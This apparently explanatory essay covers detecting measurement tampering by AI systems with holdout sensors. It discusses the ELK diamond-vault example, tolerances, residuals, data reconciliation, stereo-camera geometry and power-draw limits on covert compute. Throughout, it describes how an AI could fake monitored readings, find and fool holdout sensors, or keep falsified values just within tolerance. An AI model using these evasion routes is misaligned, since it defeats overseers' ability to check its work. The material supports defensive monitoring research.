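# Establishing how monitored and holdout sensors should agree when no tampering has occurred

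## What the comparison needs before it can reveal tampering

Measurement tampering is the manipulation of measurements so that they show a good result that hasn't happened. It is a concern in artificial intelligence wherever people judge a system by instruments that the system can affect. For example, a reward based on a camera image goes up just as much when something makes the image look better as when the scene itself improves. One proposed check is to leave some sensors out of the judging and compare them with the sensors that are used. This comparison can reveal tampering only if someone already knows how the two sets of sensors would agree without it.

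### The diamond in the vault

The usual example comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report what it has worked out about a situation when the readings people look at do not show it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose many sensors and actuators protect a diamond from thieves. An AI operates the actuators. Its predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video rates highest.

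The procedure never refers to the diamond itself, so actions that keep the thief out and actions that leave a fake on the pedestal can produce the same video and get the same rating. Many action sequences are also too complicated for a person to tell which kind they are by reading them. Christiano and colleagues consider adding more cameras, perhaps ones that watch one another. They think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, partly because a sophisticated enough system might defeat any such array, and partly because they do not want people to have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. Comparing sensors is more modest than the approach they prefer, which is to have the predictor report the tampering, since the predictor could hardly predict a faked video correctly without taking the fakery into account.

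Tampering here means any action that makes readings look right when the thing being measured is not. Examples include sending a false signal through the camera's cable and hanging a picture of a diamond in front of an intact camera. The vault's camera is a monitored sensor because its readings are used to train, reward or judge the system under suspicion, which therefore has a reason to falsify them. The readings of a holdout sensor, such as a second camera that only the overseers look at, play no part in training, rewarding or judging that system.

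### Wentworth's proposal

In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, John Wentworth narrows the problem to whether there is a screen in front of the camera. He asks only whether the predictor expects the planner, the part of the AI that chooses actions, to interfere with the sensors, and drops the attempt to have a model answer questions in ordinary language.

Write *M* for the monitored readings, *H* for the holdout readings and *A* for a plan. The predictor is a model of all the sensors together, so for any plan it gives a joint probability distribution over *M* and *H*. The planner chooses

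*A*\* = argmax over *A* of E[ *u*(*M* after the plan) | do(*A*), *M* before the plan ],

which is the plan with the highest expected value of some function *u* of the later monitored readings, given the earlier ones. The notation do(*A*) means that the planner actually carries out *A*. Wentworth also assumes that a plan cannot affect readings taken before it begins, and that the predictor's model reflects this.

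The formula does not include *H*, so the planner gains nothing by also faking what the holdout sensors see. A plan that fakes the diamond's appearance for only the monitored sensors and a plan that fakes it for every sensor in the room produce the same *M*, so they get the same score. If the extra work uses up resources that could have made faking *M* easier or more reliable, the second plan scores worse. A planner that tampers should therefore tend to leave the holdout sensors alone, and a mismatch between *H* and *M* is evidence that it has tampered.

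The argument relies on the planner's objective ignoring the holdout sensors, not on keeping them secret. Wentworth withholds their readings from the planner while it plans, but the predictor trains on them, so the model that the planner searches already describes them. Ignoring them is a weaker protection than it may sound, because the objective doesn't discourage plans that fake them too. When faking every sensor is no harder than faking *M* alone, the formula does not favor the plan that leaves a trace.

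Wentworth thinks the method probably suffices against the planner, but not against an outside thief, who wants to fool the human overseers and so has a reason to screen every sensor. If the thief knows the diamond only roughly, earlier readings can serve as the holdout. The real stone may have a tiny flaw that the thief's picture lacks, and comparing the later image with the earlier one would show the difference. A commenter suggests planting such a mark on purpose, for instance a scratch in the camera that nobody could learn about from the diamond alone. Comparing against earlier readings works only if some of them are real. Wentworth has no solution for a thief who can copy the actual diamond perfectly, though he expects that a solution exists.

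In this version, both *M* and *H* are the predictor's forecasts for a plan that nobody has carried out, so overseers can reject the plan before the diamond is gone. However, the comparison depends on the predictor. If the predictor is wrong about what the holdout sensors would show under an unusual plan, it can produce a mismatch where there would be no tampering, or hide one where there would be. Recorded readings remove that dependence, but they arrive after the act and are subject to noise, faults and clocks that run out of step. In both versions, the overseer has to know beforehand which combinations of *M* and *H* to expect when there is no tampering.

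### Two cameras and one screen

A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that a cross-check requires knowing how the two readings should relate under different levels of tampering. In the commenter's example, two identical cameras, one monitored and one held out, hang from the ceiling and point down at the room. Unless there is tampering, their images agree up to a shift of perhaps one pixel, because the cameras are in slightly different places.

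Even this easy case takes some knowledge to set up. An overseer who expected identical images would see a mismatch in every frame, and one who allowed a shift of fifty pixels might miss a crude forgery. The comment is also right to ask about tampering as well as its absence, since a mismatch is evidence only to the extent that it is more common with tampering than without. In symbols, its weight is the ratio

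P(mismatch | tampering) / P(mismatch | no tampering).

Suppose a mismatch occurs in 80% of hours with tampering and 1% of hours without it. Seeing a mismatch then multiplies the odds of tampering by 80, the ratio of the two rates. If a badly chosen pixel allowance produces mismatches in 40% of hours without tampering, the factor drops to 2. An overseer who has never established the mismatch rate without tampering cannot tell whether a mismatch is strong evidence of tampering or almost none.

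The top of the fraction, the rate of mismatches under tampering, can also be too low. As the comment goes on to say, a screen placed well away from both cameras to fool the monitored one may fool the holdout camera as well. Both then show the same false diamond, and their images agree to within a pixel, as they would without tampering. This can happen even if the planner has no reason to deceive the holdout sensor, because the most convenient way to deceive the monitored one may deceive both. In the numbers above, mismatches would then be as rare with tampering as without, and the ratio would fall to 1.

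Another commenter expects this to get worse as the number of monitored sensors grows. A small trick at the lens is enough to fool a single monitored camera, but when there is a grid of cameras with a few held out, the easiest approach is probably to make one thing that fools them all, such as a counterfeit diamond. The commenter suggests holding out whole kinds of data, for example by using a microphone or a scale rather than another camera, so that faking the held-out data has nothing in common with faking the monitored data.

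Establishing how the holdout sensor's readings should relate to the monitored ones is a hard problem because it usually takes more work when the holdout is more useful against tampering. Two identical cameras side by side are easy to compare, but they are also easy to fool together. Fooling both a camera and a scale is harder, but an image and a weight can't be compared directly.

Another objection in the comments is that repeated use weakens the check. If overseers change the AI's design after each mismatch and try again, they are in effect selecting for designs that produce no mismatch, which a design can achieve by faking all the sensors. Wentworth agreed that his proposal is a way to learn that a project has failed, and that it should be used only once. Another commenter thought this limit too strict, arguing that a pass after several failures is still evidence of honesty, though weaker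 with each failure, and that it weakens more slowly when the holdout sensors are hard to fake and little information about them leaks out. Establishing the expected relationship also requires looking at holdout readings, often many of them. This does not weaken the check in the same way, provided that overseers use what they learn only for the comparison and never to design or train the system.

### Christiano's counterexamples

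Paul Christiano replied to a family of such proposals in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. He claims only that the failures he describes are possible and does not estimate how likely they are.

Christiano's first counterexample concerns a different use of extra sensors, in which people check their readings before labelling training data for a question-answering model. The model might learn to predict all the readings, including the extra ones, and give the answer a person would infer from the full set. Christiano thinks this need not be much harder than doing the same for the original sensors alone. The objection as stated doesn't apply to Wentworth's proposal, which trains no such model. It is still a good reason to keep holdout readings out of training labels, because a sensor that informs the labels becomes a monitored one.

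An AI might notice the extra sensors, or infer their likely locations from the overseers' past behaviour, and then tamper with every one it finds. Some kinds of tampering would also leave no difference for any sensor to detect. Christiano imagines an army of tiny machines that take the objects in the room apart and replace them with copies that respond correctly to almost any test. Even a carefully established relationship between the sensors would not reveal this tampering, because readings from the copies would still satisfy it.

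He also considers running experiments to expose tampering, but warns that running an experiment proposed by an AI could itself cause the tampering. The overseers could limit themselves to actions simple enough to understand fully, but it is less clear that such experiments would uncover a clever deception. This restriction matters less for calibration, because a calibration run only has to record how untampered readings behave.

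### Residuals, tolerances and reference data

The expected relationship is the rule, with its stated error, that links monitored and holdout readings when there is no tampering. In the simplest arrangement it is a function *f* that predicts the holdout reading *h* from the monitored reading *m* and from known conditions *c*, such as temperature. The residual is the difference between a reading and its predicted value:

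*r* = *h* − *f*(*m*, *c*).

The tolerance is the largest residual that the overseers accept without raising an alarm. They may also set it on residuals accumulated over time, which helps when each discrepancy is small. A false alarm is an alarm raised when there was no tampering.

Suppose the holdout sensor is a scale under the pedestal. The pedestal weighs 5,000 grams and the ten-carat diamond weighs 2, so the scale should read 5,002 grams while the monitored camera shows the diamond in place. A reading of 5,001.9 leaves a residual of −0.1 grams, which may just be noise. If someone takes the diamond and hangs a picture in front of the camera, the residual is about −2 grams. This theft raises an alarm if the tolerance is 0.5 grams, but not if it is 3 grams. A cleaner who leaves a glove on the pedestal causes a false alarm. If a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy that weighs exactly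 2 grams, the scale can't detect the theft.

The overseers set the relationship and its tolerance from readings called reference data, which are useful only if nobody was tampering with the sensors at the time. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) builds this requirement into its test problems for language models. A "trusted" set of cases contains only actions that the overseers understand well enough to avoid tampering. In a wider "untrusted" set, tampering sometimes happens, and the overseers do not know when. The detector has to decide whether the desired outcome occurred in cases where every measurement indicates that it did. A search for disagreement between the measurements would pass all of these cases, as it would pass the two ceiling cameras behind one screen.

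The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a related method that looks inside the model. It uses a training set without sensor tampering to find the normal reason why the diamond keeps appearing on camera, then tests whether the same reason applies to a new case. Because the method checks how readings come about, it might in principle catch a fake that satisfies every rule about the readings themselves, but it needs clean reference data just as much as those rules do.

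### Forms the relationship can take

Two sensors rarely relate as simply as two identical cameras do. The table gives five common forms, each with an example from the vault.

| Form | The rule without tampering | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | *h* equals *m*, within a stated error | Two cameras side by side show the same scene |
| Conservation balance | What enters, minus what leaves, equals the change in what is inside | A door counter and the room camera agree on the number of people inside |
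| Upper or lower bound | *h* stays above or below a limit that depends on *m* | While the camera shows the diamond, the scale reads at least pedestal plus diamond |
| Time-lagged response | *h* follows an earlier value of *m* | The camera shows the lamps going on, and the display case warms up some minutes later |
| Conditional distribution | Given *m*, *h* falls within a known spread of values | While the camera shows an empty room, the microphone usually records a low level of noise |

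The conditional distribution is the general case, and the other forms are special cases of it. Equality is a distribution packed tightly around *m*, and a bound leaves almost no probability on one side of a limit. The forms differ in how much freedom they leave a forger. A bound catches errors in only one direction, so the thief in the example could replace the diamond with a lump of lead. A conservation balance ties several quantities together, so a forger who changes one must adjust another to match. It also requires sensors on every way in and out, since missing one causes false alarms even without tampering. With a lagged response, the overseers need to know both the delay and the size of the effect, and comparing at the wrong delay can make genuine readings look forged. For very different sensors, a conditional distribution is often the only form available, and a single reading is then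 seldom strong evidence.

An overseer can establish how the monitored and holdout sensors should agree in three ways. The first is to derive the relationship from physical law, which assumes that the law holds in the actual installation and that the overseer knows the constants, the layout and the instruments' errors. The second is to infer it from past readings, which assumes that those readings were free of tampering and that later conditions will resemble the earlier ones. The third is to do a calibration run, recording both sensors under conditions the overseer controls or witnesses, which assumes that nobody interferes during the run and that the sensors will relate in the same way in ordinary operation.

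## Deriving the relationship from physical law

Physical law can predict how two sensors' readings should relate before either sensor has taken one. If water flows into a tank faster than it flows out, the level rises, and the width of the tank determines how quickly. An overseer who derives the expected relationship this way doesn't need a long record of past readings, so tampering hidden in such a record does less harm. But the law contains constants, which come from design drawings, data sheets or measurements. If the overseer knows them only roughly, even a correct law may rule out very few combinations of readings.

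The derivation begins with a law that contains both the monitored and the holdout readings, or quantities the overseer can calculate from them. The overseer rearranges the law to predict the holdout reading, and the difference between the actual and predicted readings is the residual. The overseer then works out how far measurement errors alone could push the residual from zero. Finally, the overseer lists every condition that must hold for the law to apply, for example that the tank doesn't leak, because a failed assumption can produce the same residual as tampering.

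### A tank with two flow meters and a level gauge

Suppose an AI operates a water tank, and its overseers judge it by two flow meters, one on the inlet and one on the outlet. These are the monitored sensors. The holdout is a level gauge. The law is conservation of mass, which for water amounts to saying that the volume in the tank changes by what flows in minus what flows out. Ahmed and Zhou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, use this balance to model a tank in a water treatment testbed, taking its dimensions from the design documents. If the walls are vertical, the residual is

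*r* = *h* − (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *t* / *a*,

where *h* is the rise that the gauge shows, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the metered inflow and outflow, *t* is the time and *a* is the area of the tank.

The meters show 10 litres per minute flowing in and 6 flowing out for 30 minutes, so the tank should gain 120 litres. The tank's area is 2 m², so each litre raises the level by half a millimetre, and the gauge reading should rise by 60 mm.

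No gauge will show exactly 60 mm, and the next step is to find out how close it should come. When errors are small and independent, the standard error of the residual follows from

σ*ᵣ*² = Σ (∂*r*/∂*xᵢ*)² σ*ᵢ*²,

where each *xᵢ* is one of the measured quantities, σ*ᵢ* is its standard error, and the derivative tells how much the residual moves when that quantity moves. Say the inflow meter has a standard error of 0.1 litres per minute and the outflow meter one of 0.06, and that these errors are constant, so a meter that reads slightly high at the start of the half hour reads high by the same amount at the end. Over 30 minutes they come to 3 litres and 1.8 litres, or 1.5 mm and 0.9 mm of water. Each level reading has a standard error of 2 mm, and the rise is the difference between two readings, which gives 2 × √2, or about 2.8 mm. The combined error is

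√(1.5² + 0.9² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.3 mm.

If the overseers set the tolerance at three standard errors ("three sigma"), a common choice used here only as an illustration, they accept residuals of up to 10 mm. Over 2 m² that is 20 litres, a sixth of the water the tank was supposed to gain. If the real outflow is 7 litres per minute while the meter shows 6, the level rises by only 45 mm, and the residual of −15 mm triggers an alarm. A real outflow of 6.5 litres per minute would go undetected, because the residual of −7.5 mm is within the tolerance.

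A longer interval improves the check only up to a point. The error of the level readings stays at 2.8 mm however long the interval, but the effect of the constant meter errors grows in proportion to time. It reaches 28 mm after eight hours, when the three-sigma tolerance is about 84 mm, or 169 litres. The largest false flow that can go undetected falls from 0.67 litres per minute over half an hour to 0.35 over eight hours. It can never fall below 0.35, because that is three times the combined error of the two meters. Checking the whole period as well as its parts is still worthwhile, because an AI that misreported just under 20 litres in each of the sixteen half hours could hide nearly 320 litres from the half-hour checks, almost twice the eight-hour tolerance.

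The overseer also has to know what kind of errors the meters make. If the errors were random and independent from one minute to the next, most would cancel, and after eight hours they would contribute only about 1.3 mm. An overseer who wrongly assumed this would set an eight-hour tolerance of about 9 mm, and the meters' constant errors would then cause false alarms on most days without tampering.

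The balance assumes that water enters and leaves only through the two metered pipes, that the tank has the same area at every height, and that the gauge's scale does not change. The last assumption can fail if the gauge is ultrasonic, as many level gauges are. These gauges time an echo from the water's surface, and sound travels faster in warmer air. Ahmed and Zhou give its speed as 331.45 metres per second at 0 °C, plus 0.607 for each degree above that. Suppose the gauge hangs a metre above the water and has no correction for temperature. If the air warms from 20 to 25 °C during the half hour, sound travels 0.9% faster, the echo returns sooner, and the gauge shows the water nearly 9 mm too high. That error is almost as large as the whole tolerance, even with no tampering. A thermometer beside the gauge would allow a correction, as long as the AI does not also control the thermometer.

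The balance can't detect tampering at all if it changes both flow readings by the same amount, because only the difference between inflow and outflow affects the level. If the real flows are 12 and 8 litres per minute and the meters show 10 and 6, the gauge still rises by 60 mm. If overseers care about how much water passes through the tank, they need another relationship, perhaps one between the outflow and the electricity the pump uses.

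### Analytical redundancy

An engineer who wants to check a sensor can install another of the same kind next to it, or can calculate what it should read from other measurements and a model. The second approach is called analytical redundancy. Lesi, Juliato and colleagues (2021), in *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems*, point out that it usually takes little extra work, because engineers already need a model of the system to design its controller, and running the model takes a few multiplications and additions. In their example, a car is travelling at 50 miles per hour with a known throttle position, and the next speed reading is 70. No real car could accelerate that quickly. They add that residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values, are never constantly zero even in a healthy system, because of noise and imperfect models, so overseers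 have to look at statistical properties such as the running average.

The idea long predates its use against attackers. Merrill (1988), in *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines*, surveyed it as a way to make engine controls more reliable. *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* separates generating a residual from deciding what to do about it, and argues for putting the effort into the first step by choosing residuals that remain reliable when the model is slightly wrong. For the tank, this could mean calculating the balance over half an hour rather than ten seconds, because a ten-second balance would depend on exactly how the surface sloshes.

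A useful residual contains only things somebody has measured. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022), which applies the technique to a large X-ray laser, defines analytical redundancy relations in this way and adds that they must hold whenever there is no fault. A model usually also contains unmeasured quantities, and the overseer has to eliminate them. If the readings depend linearly on the unknown true state, this is a matter of matrix algebra. Write the readings as

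*y* = *Cx* + ε,

where *x* is the true state, *C* describes how each sensor responds to it, and ε is the error. Then find a matrix *V* for which *VC* = 0. Multiplying the readings by it gives *Vy* = *V*ε, from which the true state has disappeared. What remains is zero apart from the sensors' errors, whatever the tank was really doing. Engineers call this a parity relation.

For the tank, let *x* be the true volumes in and out, and let *y* be the metered volume in, the metered volume out, and the gain in stored water calculated from the gauge. The rows of *C* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), where the last row reflects that the gain in storage is the volume in minus the volume out. Then *V* = (1, −1, −1) satisfies *VC* = 0, and *Vy* is the volume in, minus the volume out, minus the gain in storage. This is the same mass balance as before, but in litres and with the opposite sign. In a plant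 with hundreds of sensors, the balances are much harder to spot by eye, but solving *VC* = 0 finds them. *New perspectives for the fitness fatigue model* (2026), a work on sports training that borrows the method from control engineering, describes the result as the ability to reconstruct one sensor's output from the others.

When readings depend on what happened earlier, the overseer stacks the equations for several moments in time and does the same elimination on the whole stack. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) describes this version, in which the "order" of the parity matrix sets how much history the check uses. A longer history gives more equations, though some may already follow from the others. In this way, a physical law can yield a time-lagged relationship, such as the one between the vault's lamps and the warmth of its display case.

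Overseers should first check that a residual exists. Each independent equation removes one unknown, so they need at least one more equation than there are unknowns. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) starts from a battery cell with four equations and five unknown variables. Without sensors, the system is one equation short, so there is nothing to check. Each sensor on an unknown adds an equation, so the first sensor makes the system solvable and the second provides the first test. Counting can mislead when one part of a system has equations to spare and another has too few, but it is a quick way to find out that a planned holdout sensor would not provide a check. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) explains that this kind of analysis needs only the structure of the model, meaning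 which variables appear in which equations. Overseers can therefore do it before they know the constants, while they are still deciding where to put the sensors.

Engineers developed most of these methods to detect faults, but an attacker can deliberately keep false readings within the tolerance. Ahmed and Zhou describe a system that raises an alarm when a reading differs from its prediction by more than a threshold τ. An attacker who knows the prediction and the threshold can report the prediction plus τ every time without triggering the alarm. They also warn that the method fails if the attacker controls all the sensors and actuators in the relationship. A holdout sensor addresses the second problem, provided the attacker can't reach it. It doesn't solve the first, so the 20 litres matters because a system that falsifies its readings can exploit a tolerance meant for honest errors.

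### Data reconciliation

Chemical engineers have had to deal with balances that don't quite balance since the early 1960s. Their method, data reconciliation, adjusts all the measurements by the smallest plausible amounts that make the balances hold exactly, and then asks whether those amounts were believable. In symbols, it looks for corrected values *x̂ᵢ* that minimise

Σ ((*x̂ᵢ* − *xᵢ*) / σ*ᵢ*)²

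subject to the balances. Dividing by the standard error σ*ᵢ* means that an accurate meter hardly moves, while a poor one may move a lot.

Suppose that after half an hour the tank's gauge has risen by 54 mm instead of 60. The meters show 300 litres in and 180 out, but the gauge accounts for only 108 litres of the difference, so 12 litres are missing. The standard errors are 3 litres for the inflow, 1.8 for the outflow and 5.7 for the storage. Their squares, the variances, are 9, 3.2 and 32, and they add up to about 44. With a single balance, the method divides the missing 12 litres in proportion to these variances:

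| Quantity | Measured (litres) | Adjustment | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume in | 300 | −2.4 | 297.6 |
| Volume out | 180 | +0.9 | 180.9 |
| Gain in storage | 108 | +8.7 | 116.7 |

The reconciled figures balance. To test whether the adjustments were reasonable, the engineer divides each squared adjustment by its variance and adds the results, which gives 12² / 44 ≈ 3.3. With one balance, no tampering and normally distributed errors, this sum exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the measurements pass. A gap of 20 litres would give a sum of about 9, equivalent to three sigma on the original residual. With a single balance, the test gives the same information as the residual. It is more useful with many balances, because one sum can test them all and the pattern of adjustments can help find the faulty instrument.

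Data reconciliation assumes that the errors are random and average to zero. A falsified reading breaks this assumption, and the method then spreads the error across the untampered sensors. In the tank, it assigns 8.7 of the missing 12 litres to the gauge because the gauge is the least accurate instrument. If the AI had falsified the outflow meter by 12 litres, the reconciled outflow would barely change, and most of the correction would fall on the gauge, the one sensor that could reveal the problem. Overseers should therefore run the test but keep the raw readings alongside the reconciled values.

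Industrial experience suggests that overseers would have many ordinary errors to deal with before any tampering occurred. Han, Shah and colleagues worked on the caustic tanks at a pulp and paper company, where an engineer described reconciling the balances as "a struggle even at the best of times". Their analysis of recorded data still found sensors with calibration errors, although the plant had few spare instruments. This is encouraging for a holdout check because a badly calibrated meter and a falsified one can look much the same in a mass balance. That similarity also means an alarm from the balance doesn't show which of the two caused it.

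### Two cameras and a flat screen

The commenter who imagined a monitored camera and a holdout camera on the same ceiling guessed that their images would differ by a shift of about a pixel. Geometry gives the actual figure. Take two identical cameras that point in the same direction from positions side by side. An object appears in a slightly different place in each image, and by similar triangles the difference, called the disparity, is

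disparity = focal length × separation / depth.

The depth is the object's distance in front of the cameras. If the focal length is in pixels, the disparity is too. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.1 metres apart, a diamond 3 metres away shifts by about 33 pixels between the two images. If the cameras were 3 mm apart, the diamond would shift by one pixel at that distance.

Suppose someone puts a flat screen 2 metres in front of the cameras and parallel to them, with a picture of the diamond on it. Every point on the screen shifts by 50 pixels, so the diamond's image is 17 pixels away from where it should be. The wall in the picture also shifts by 50 pixels, while a real wall 5 metres away would shift by 20. An overseer can notice this without knowing any of the distances, because a room with objects at different depths can't produce the same shift everywhere.

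A screen at 2.95 metres is harder to detect. Points on it shift by 33.9 pixels, 0.6 more than the diamond would, so a check on the diamond's position with a tolerance of one pixel passes. The screen must be small, though, because if it also covers part of the wall behind, that part shifts by 34 pixels instead of 20, and an overseer who compares the whole image will see the difference. Because the law concerns only where things are, a glass copy at exactly 3 metres also passes, just as one of the right weight passed on the scale.

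A tolerance of one pixel is also optimistic. If the overseer knows the focal length and the distance to the diamond to within 1%, and the separation of the cameras to within 1 mm (also 1%), each contributes an error of a third of a pixel. If locating the diamond in each image adds an error of 0.3 pixels, the combined standard error is about 0.7 pixels. With a tolerance of three standard errors, a little over 2 pixels, a small screen up to 18 cm in front of the diamond would pass.

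Moving the cameras further apart, to 0.5 metres, shrinks the depth within which a screen can go undetected only from 18 cm to about 13 cm. The screen at 2.95 metres then differs from the diamond by nearly 3 pixels, but the 1% errors in focal length and distance have five times the effect, so the tolerance has to grow to about 7 pixels. Measuring the constants more accurately would help more, and here it would take only a tape measure and a test pattern.

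### Computation and power draw

Constants aren't always easy to determine, even when the law is well established. The best worked example comes from proposals to verify international agreements on AI. If such an agreement limited how much computation a state or company could use for training, inspectors would have to check that the declared computation accounts for what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers doing this with instruments outside the chips, such as power meters, which the operator's software cannot alter. The party under suspicion here is an operator, not an AI, but the comparison has the same structure. The operator's declaration corresponds to the monitored reading, and the power meter to the holdout sensor.

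Baker and colleagues warn that there is no simple way to calculate a chip's rate of computation from such measurements. A chip's utilisation may range from below 1% to about 90%, and the energy an operation needs depends on the type of arithmetic, the numbers involved, the traffic to memory and the clock speed. During training, programs also often recompute results instead of storing them, so the chip does more operations than the declared model requires. Baker and colleagues still think it may be feasible to model power use with small error bars for any given workload, but that does not settle how much an operator could gain by choosing the workload.

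Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated this for a single chip. They start from the standard law for the power that a processor uses,

*P* = *e* × *F* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *e* is the energy each one costs, and *P*₀ is overhead such as leakage, cooling and idle circuits. The clock speed cancels out of *e*, except that a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. The meter shows only *P*. A little computation at a high cost per operation and a lot of computation at a low one can give exactly the same trace.

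Kimpson and colleagues ask how much undeclared work could have run alongside the declared work without raising an alarm. They assume, in the inspector's favour, that the meter is noise-free and has not been tampered with, and that the declared work really ran. They define β as the largest undeclared computation that the power trace cannot exclude, expressed as a fraction of what the machine could do at full capacity in the declared number format.

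#### The measured bands

To quantify the law, they measured the energy used by an NVIDIA A100, a chip that data centres use to train AI models. They had it multiply matrices of known size so that they could count the operations exactly. They tested every combination of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of numerical data. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format accounts for most of this variation, a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers contribute a factor of 1.88, and the memory arrangement only 1.04.

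An inspector who can confirm the number format has a much narrower range of energy use to consider. For 16-bit numbers, a common training format, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so the energy used for the same number of operations can still vary by a factor of two.

In another experiment, the chip drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts with no declared work running, across five conditions from cold to just after heavy use. Allowing for a meter error of 5% widens this range to 59.8–101.0 watts, so the overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts.

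The remaining number is the least energy that an extra operation could use. Kimpson and colleagues ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window, added different amounts of other work, and measured how much the total energy rose. The slope for 8-bit arithmetic, which uses the least energy per operation on the chip, was 0.53 picojoules per operation, with a lower confidence limit of 0.51. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would have given a higher figure, because the total includes energy that the chip would have used anyway. A security estimate based on that figure would overstate the energy needed for undeclared work.

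#### From the bands to 1.16

The inspector's alarm is one-sided because undeclared work can only add energy. It goes off if the total exceeds the most energy that the declared work and overhead could have used, which is the highest energy use per operation times the number of declared operations, plus the highest overhead. If the declared work and overhead used less than this, undeclared operations could have used the difference without setting off the alarm.

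Let *x* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Dividing the unexplained energy by the lowest cost of an extra operation gives the first limit on undeclared work, *sx* + *b*, where

*s* = (*e*ₘₐₓ − *e*ₘᵢₙ) / *e*ᵤ and *b* = Δ*P*₀ / (*e*ᵤ × *F*ₘₐₓ).

Here *e*ₘₐₓ and *e*ₘᵢₙ are the ends of the range for declared work, *e*ᵤ is the lowest cost of undeclared work, Δ*P*₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead, and *F*ₘₐₓ is the chip's peak speed in the declared format. The undeclared work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. This sets a second limit, γ(1 − *x*), where γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the undeclared format. The smaller limit applies:

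β(*x*) = min[ *sx* + *b*, γ(1 − *x*) ].

More declared work gives more cover but leaves less room. The worst case is where the two limits meet, and solving for that point gives

β = γ(*s* + *b*) / (*s* + γ).

The measured bands supply all the inputs. The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit ones, so γ = 2. Then

*s* = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14,

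*b* = 41.2 watts / (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) = 41.2 / 159 ≈ 0.26,

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16.

The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity. Running at twice the speed for the other 58% of the time produces 1.16 times as much work as the whole machine could do in the declared format, which is how β can be greater than one. The power meter then cannot rule out any amount of undeclared work that would physically fit on the chip.

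The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit, and it may be too pessimistic because it assumes the most unfavourable end of every band at once, which perhaps no real run could reach. To see how much of the ambiguity was real, Kimpson and colleagues made pairs of runs that used nearly the same energy, one with only declared work and one with undeclared work as well. The runs with undeclared work passed the test with up to 0.41 of a machine's worth of undeclared work. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure would be a serious gap in an agreement meant to limit computation.

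#### What brings the figure down

Kimpson and colleagues then grant the inspector more knowledge and recalculate. Each row of the table keeps everything in the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | What changes in the formula | β |
|---|---|---|
| The power trace and the number format of the declared work | Starting point | 1.16 |
| The cost of the declared work, from running it again on the inspector's own hardware | Range of 1.09 picojoules narrows to 0.05 | 0.34 |
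| Undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as two measured pieces of a language model | Lowest cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip was in a working state throughout, never cold | Uncertainty in the overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

The formula also reproduces the last figure. With the narrower bands, *s* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.04, which makes β 0.059, about a twentieth of its starting value. The law and the power meter are the same in every row, so all of the improvement comes from knowing the coefficients better or assuming more about them.

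Rerunning the declared work narrows the estimate of its energy per operation only if the inspector knows the clock speed the operator used. Otherwise, the voltage change that comes with a different clock speed could by itself alter the energy per operation by an estimated factor of 1.5, and β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues mention several ways to learn the clock speed, such as an antenna beside the rack, but none is ready for use. The 0.05 picojoules is also an assumption. It fits the 2 to 3% differences they found between A100s of the same model, but a gap of 0.2 picojoules between chips from different makers would give a β of about 0.54.

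The step from 0.34 to 0.071 is different because it rests on an assumption about what the operator would want to compute. The operations that use the least energy on the chip multiply zeros, which is useless, so it is reasonable to expect useful work to use more. Kimpson and colleagues measured two pieces of one language model and state that these measurements do not set a minimum for all useful computation. An inspector who relies on 0.059 is therefore relying partly on an assumption about the operator's motives.

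The power law fits the A100 about as well as the mass balance fits a tank. In tests with different amounts of extra work, energy rose with the number of operations in an almost perfectly straight line. But the energy per operation can vary by a factor of two within one number format, and the operator decides where in that range it falls. Similarly, if a tank's area were known only to be between 1.5 and 3 m², the mass balance would still be correct, but for a metered gain of 120 litres it would predict a rise of 40 to 80 mm. An AI could then report an outflow well below the real one and still keep the level within that range.

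The area of a tank stays the same, so one careful measurement is enough, but the energy per operation changes with the workload and a measurement from one occasion does not settle its value for the next. When a coefficient varies like this, an overseer has to measure it during the check, restrict the conditions so that it cannot vary much, or accept the wide tolerance. Kimpson and colleagues show that taking the first option for the overhead, which makes up about 70% of the 0.059, would bring β down to 0.030 if a trusted on-site instrument measured it directly.

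Real installations would probably do worse than these figures. The researchers tested one model of chip, could record but not set its clock speed, and read its energy use from a counter on the chip. An inspector's meter on the power feed would also pick up cooling and power conversion, which adds to the uncertain overhead. In a data centre with thousands of chips, the operator could choose how to divide the declared work among them, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to calculate β for that case.

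## Learning the relationship from past readings

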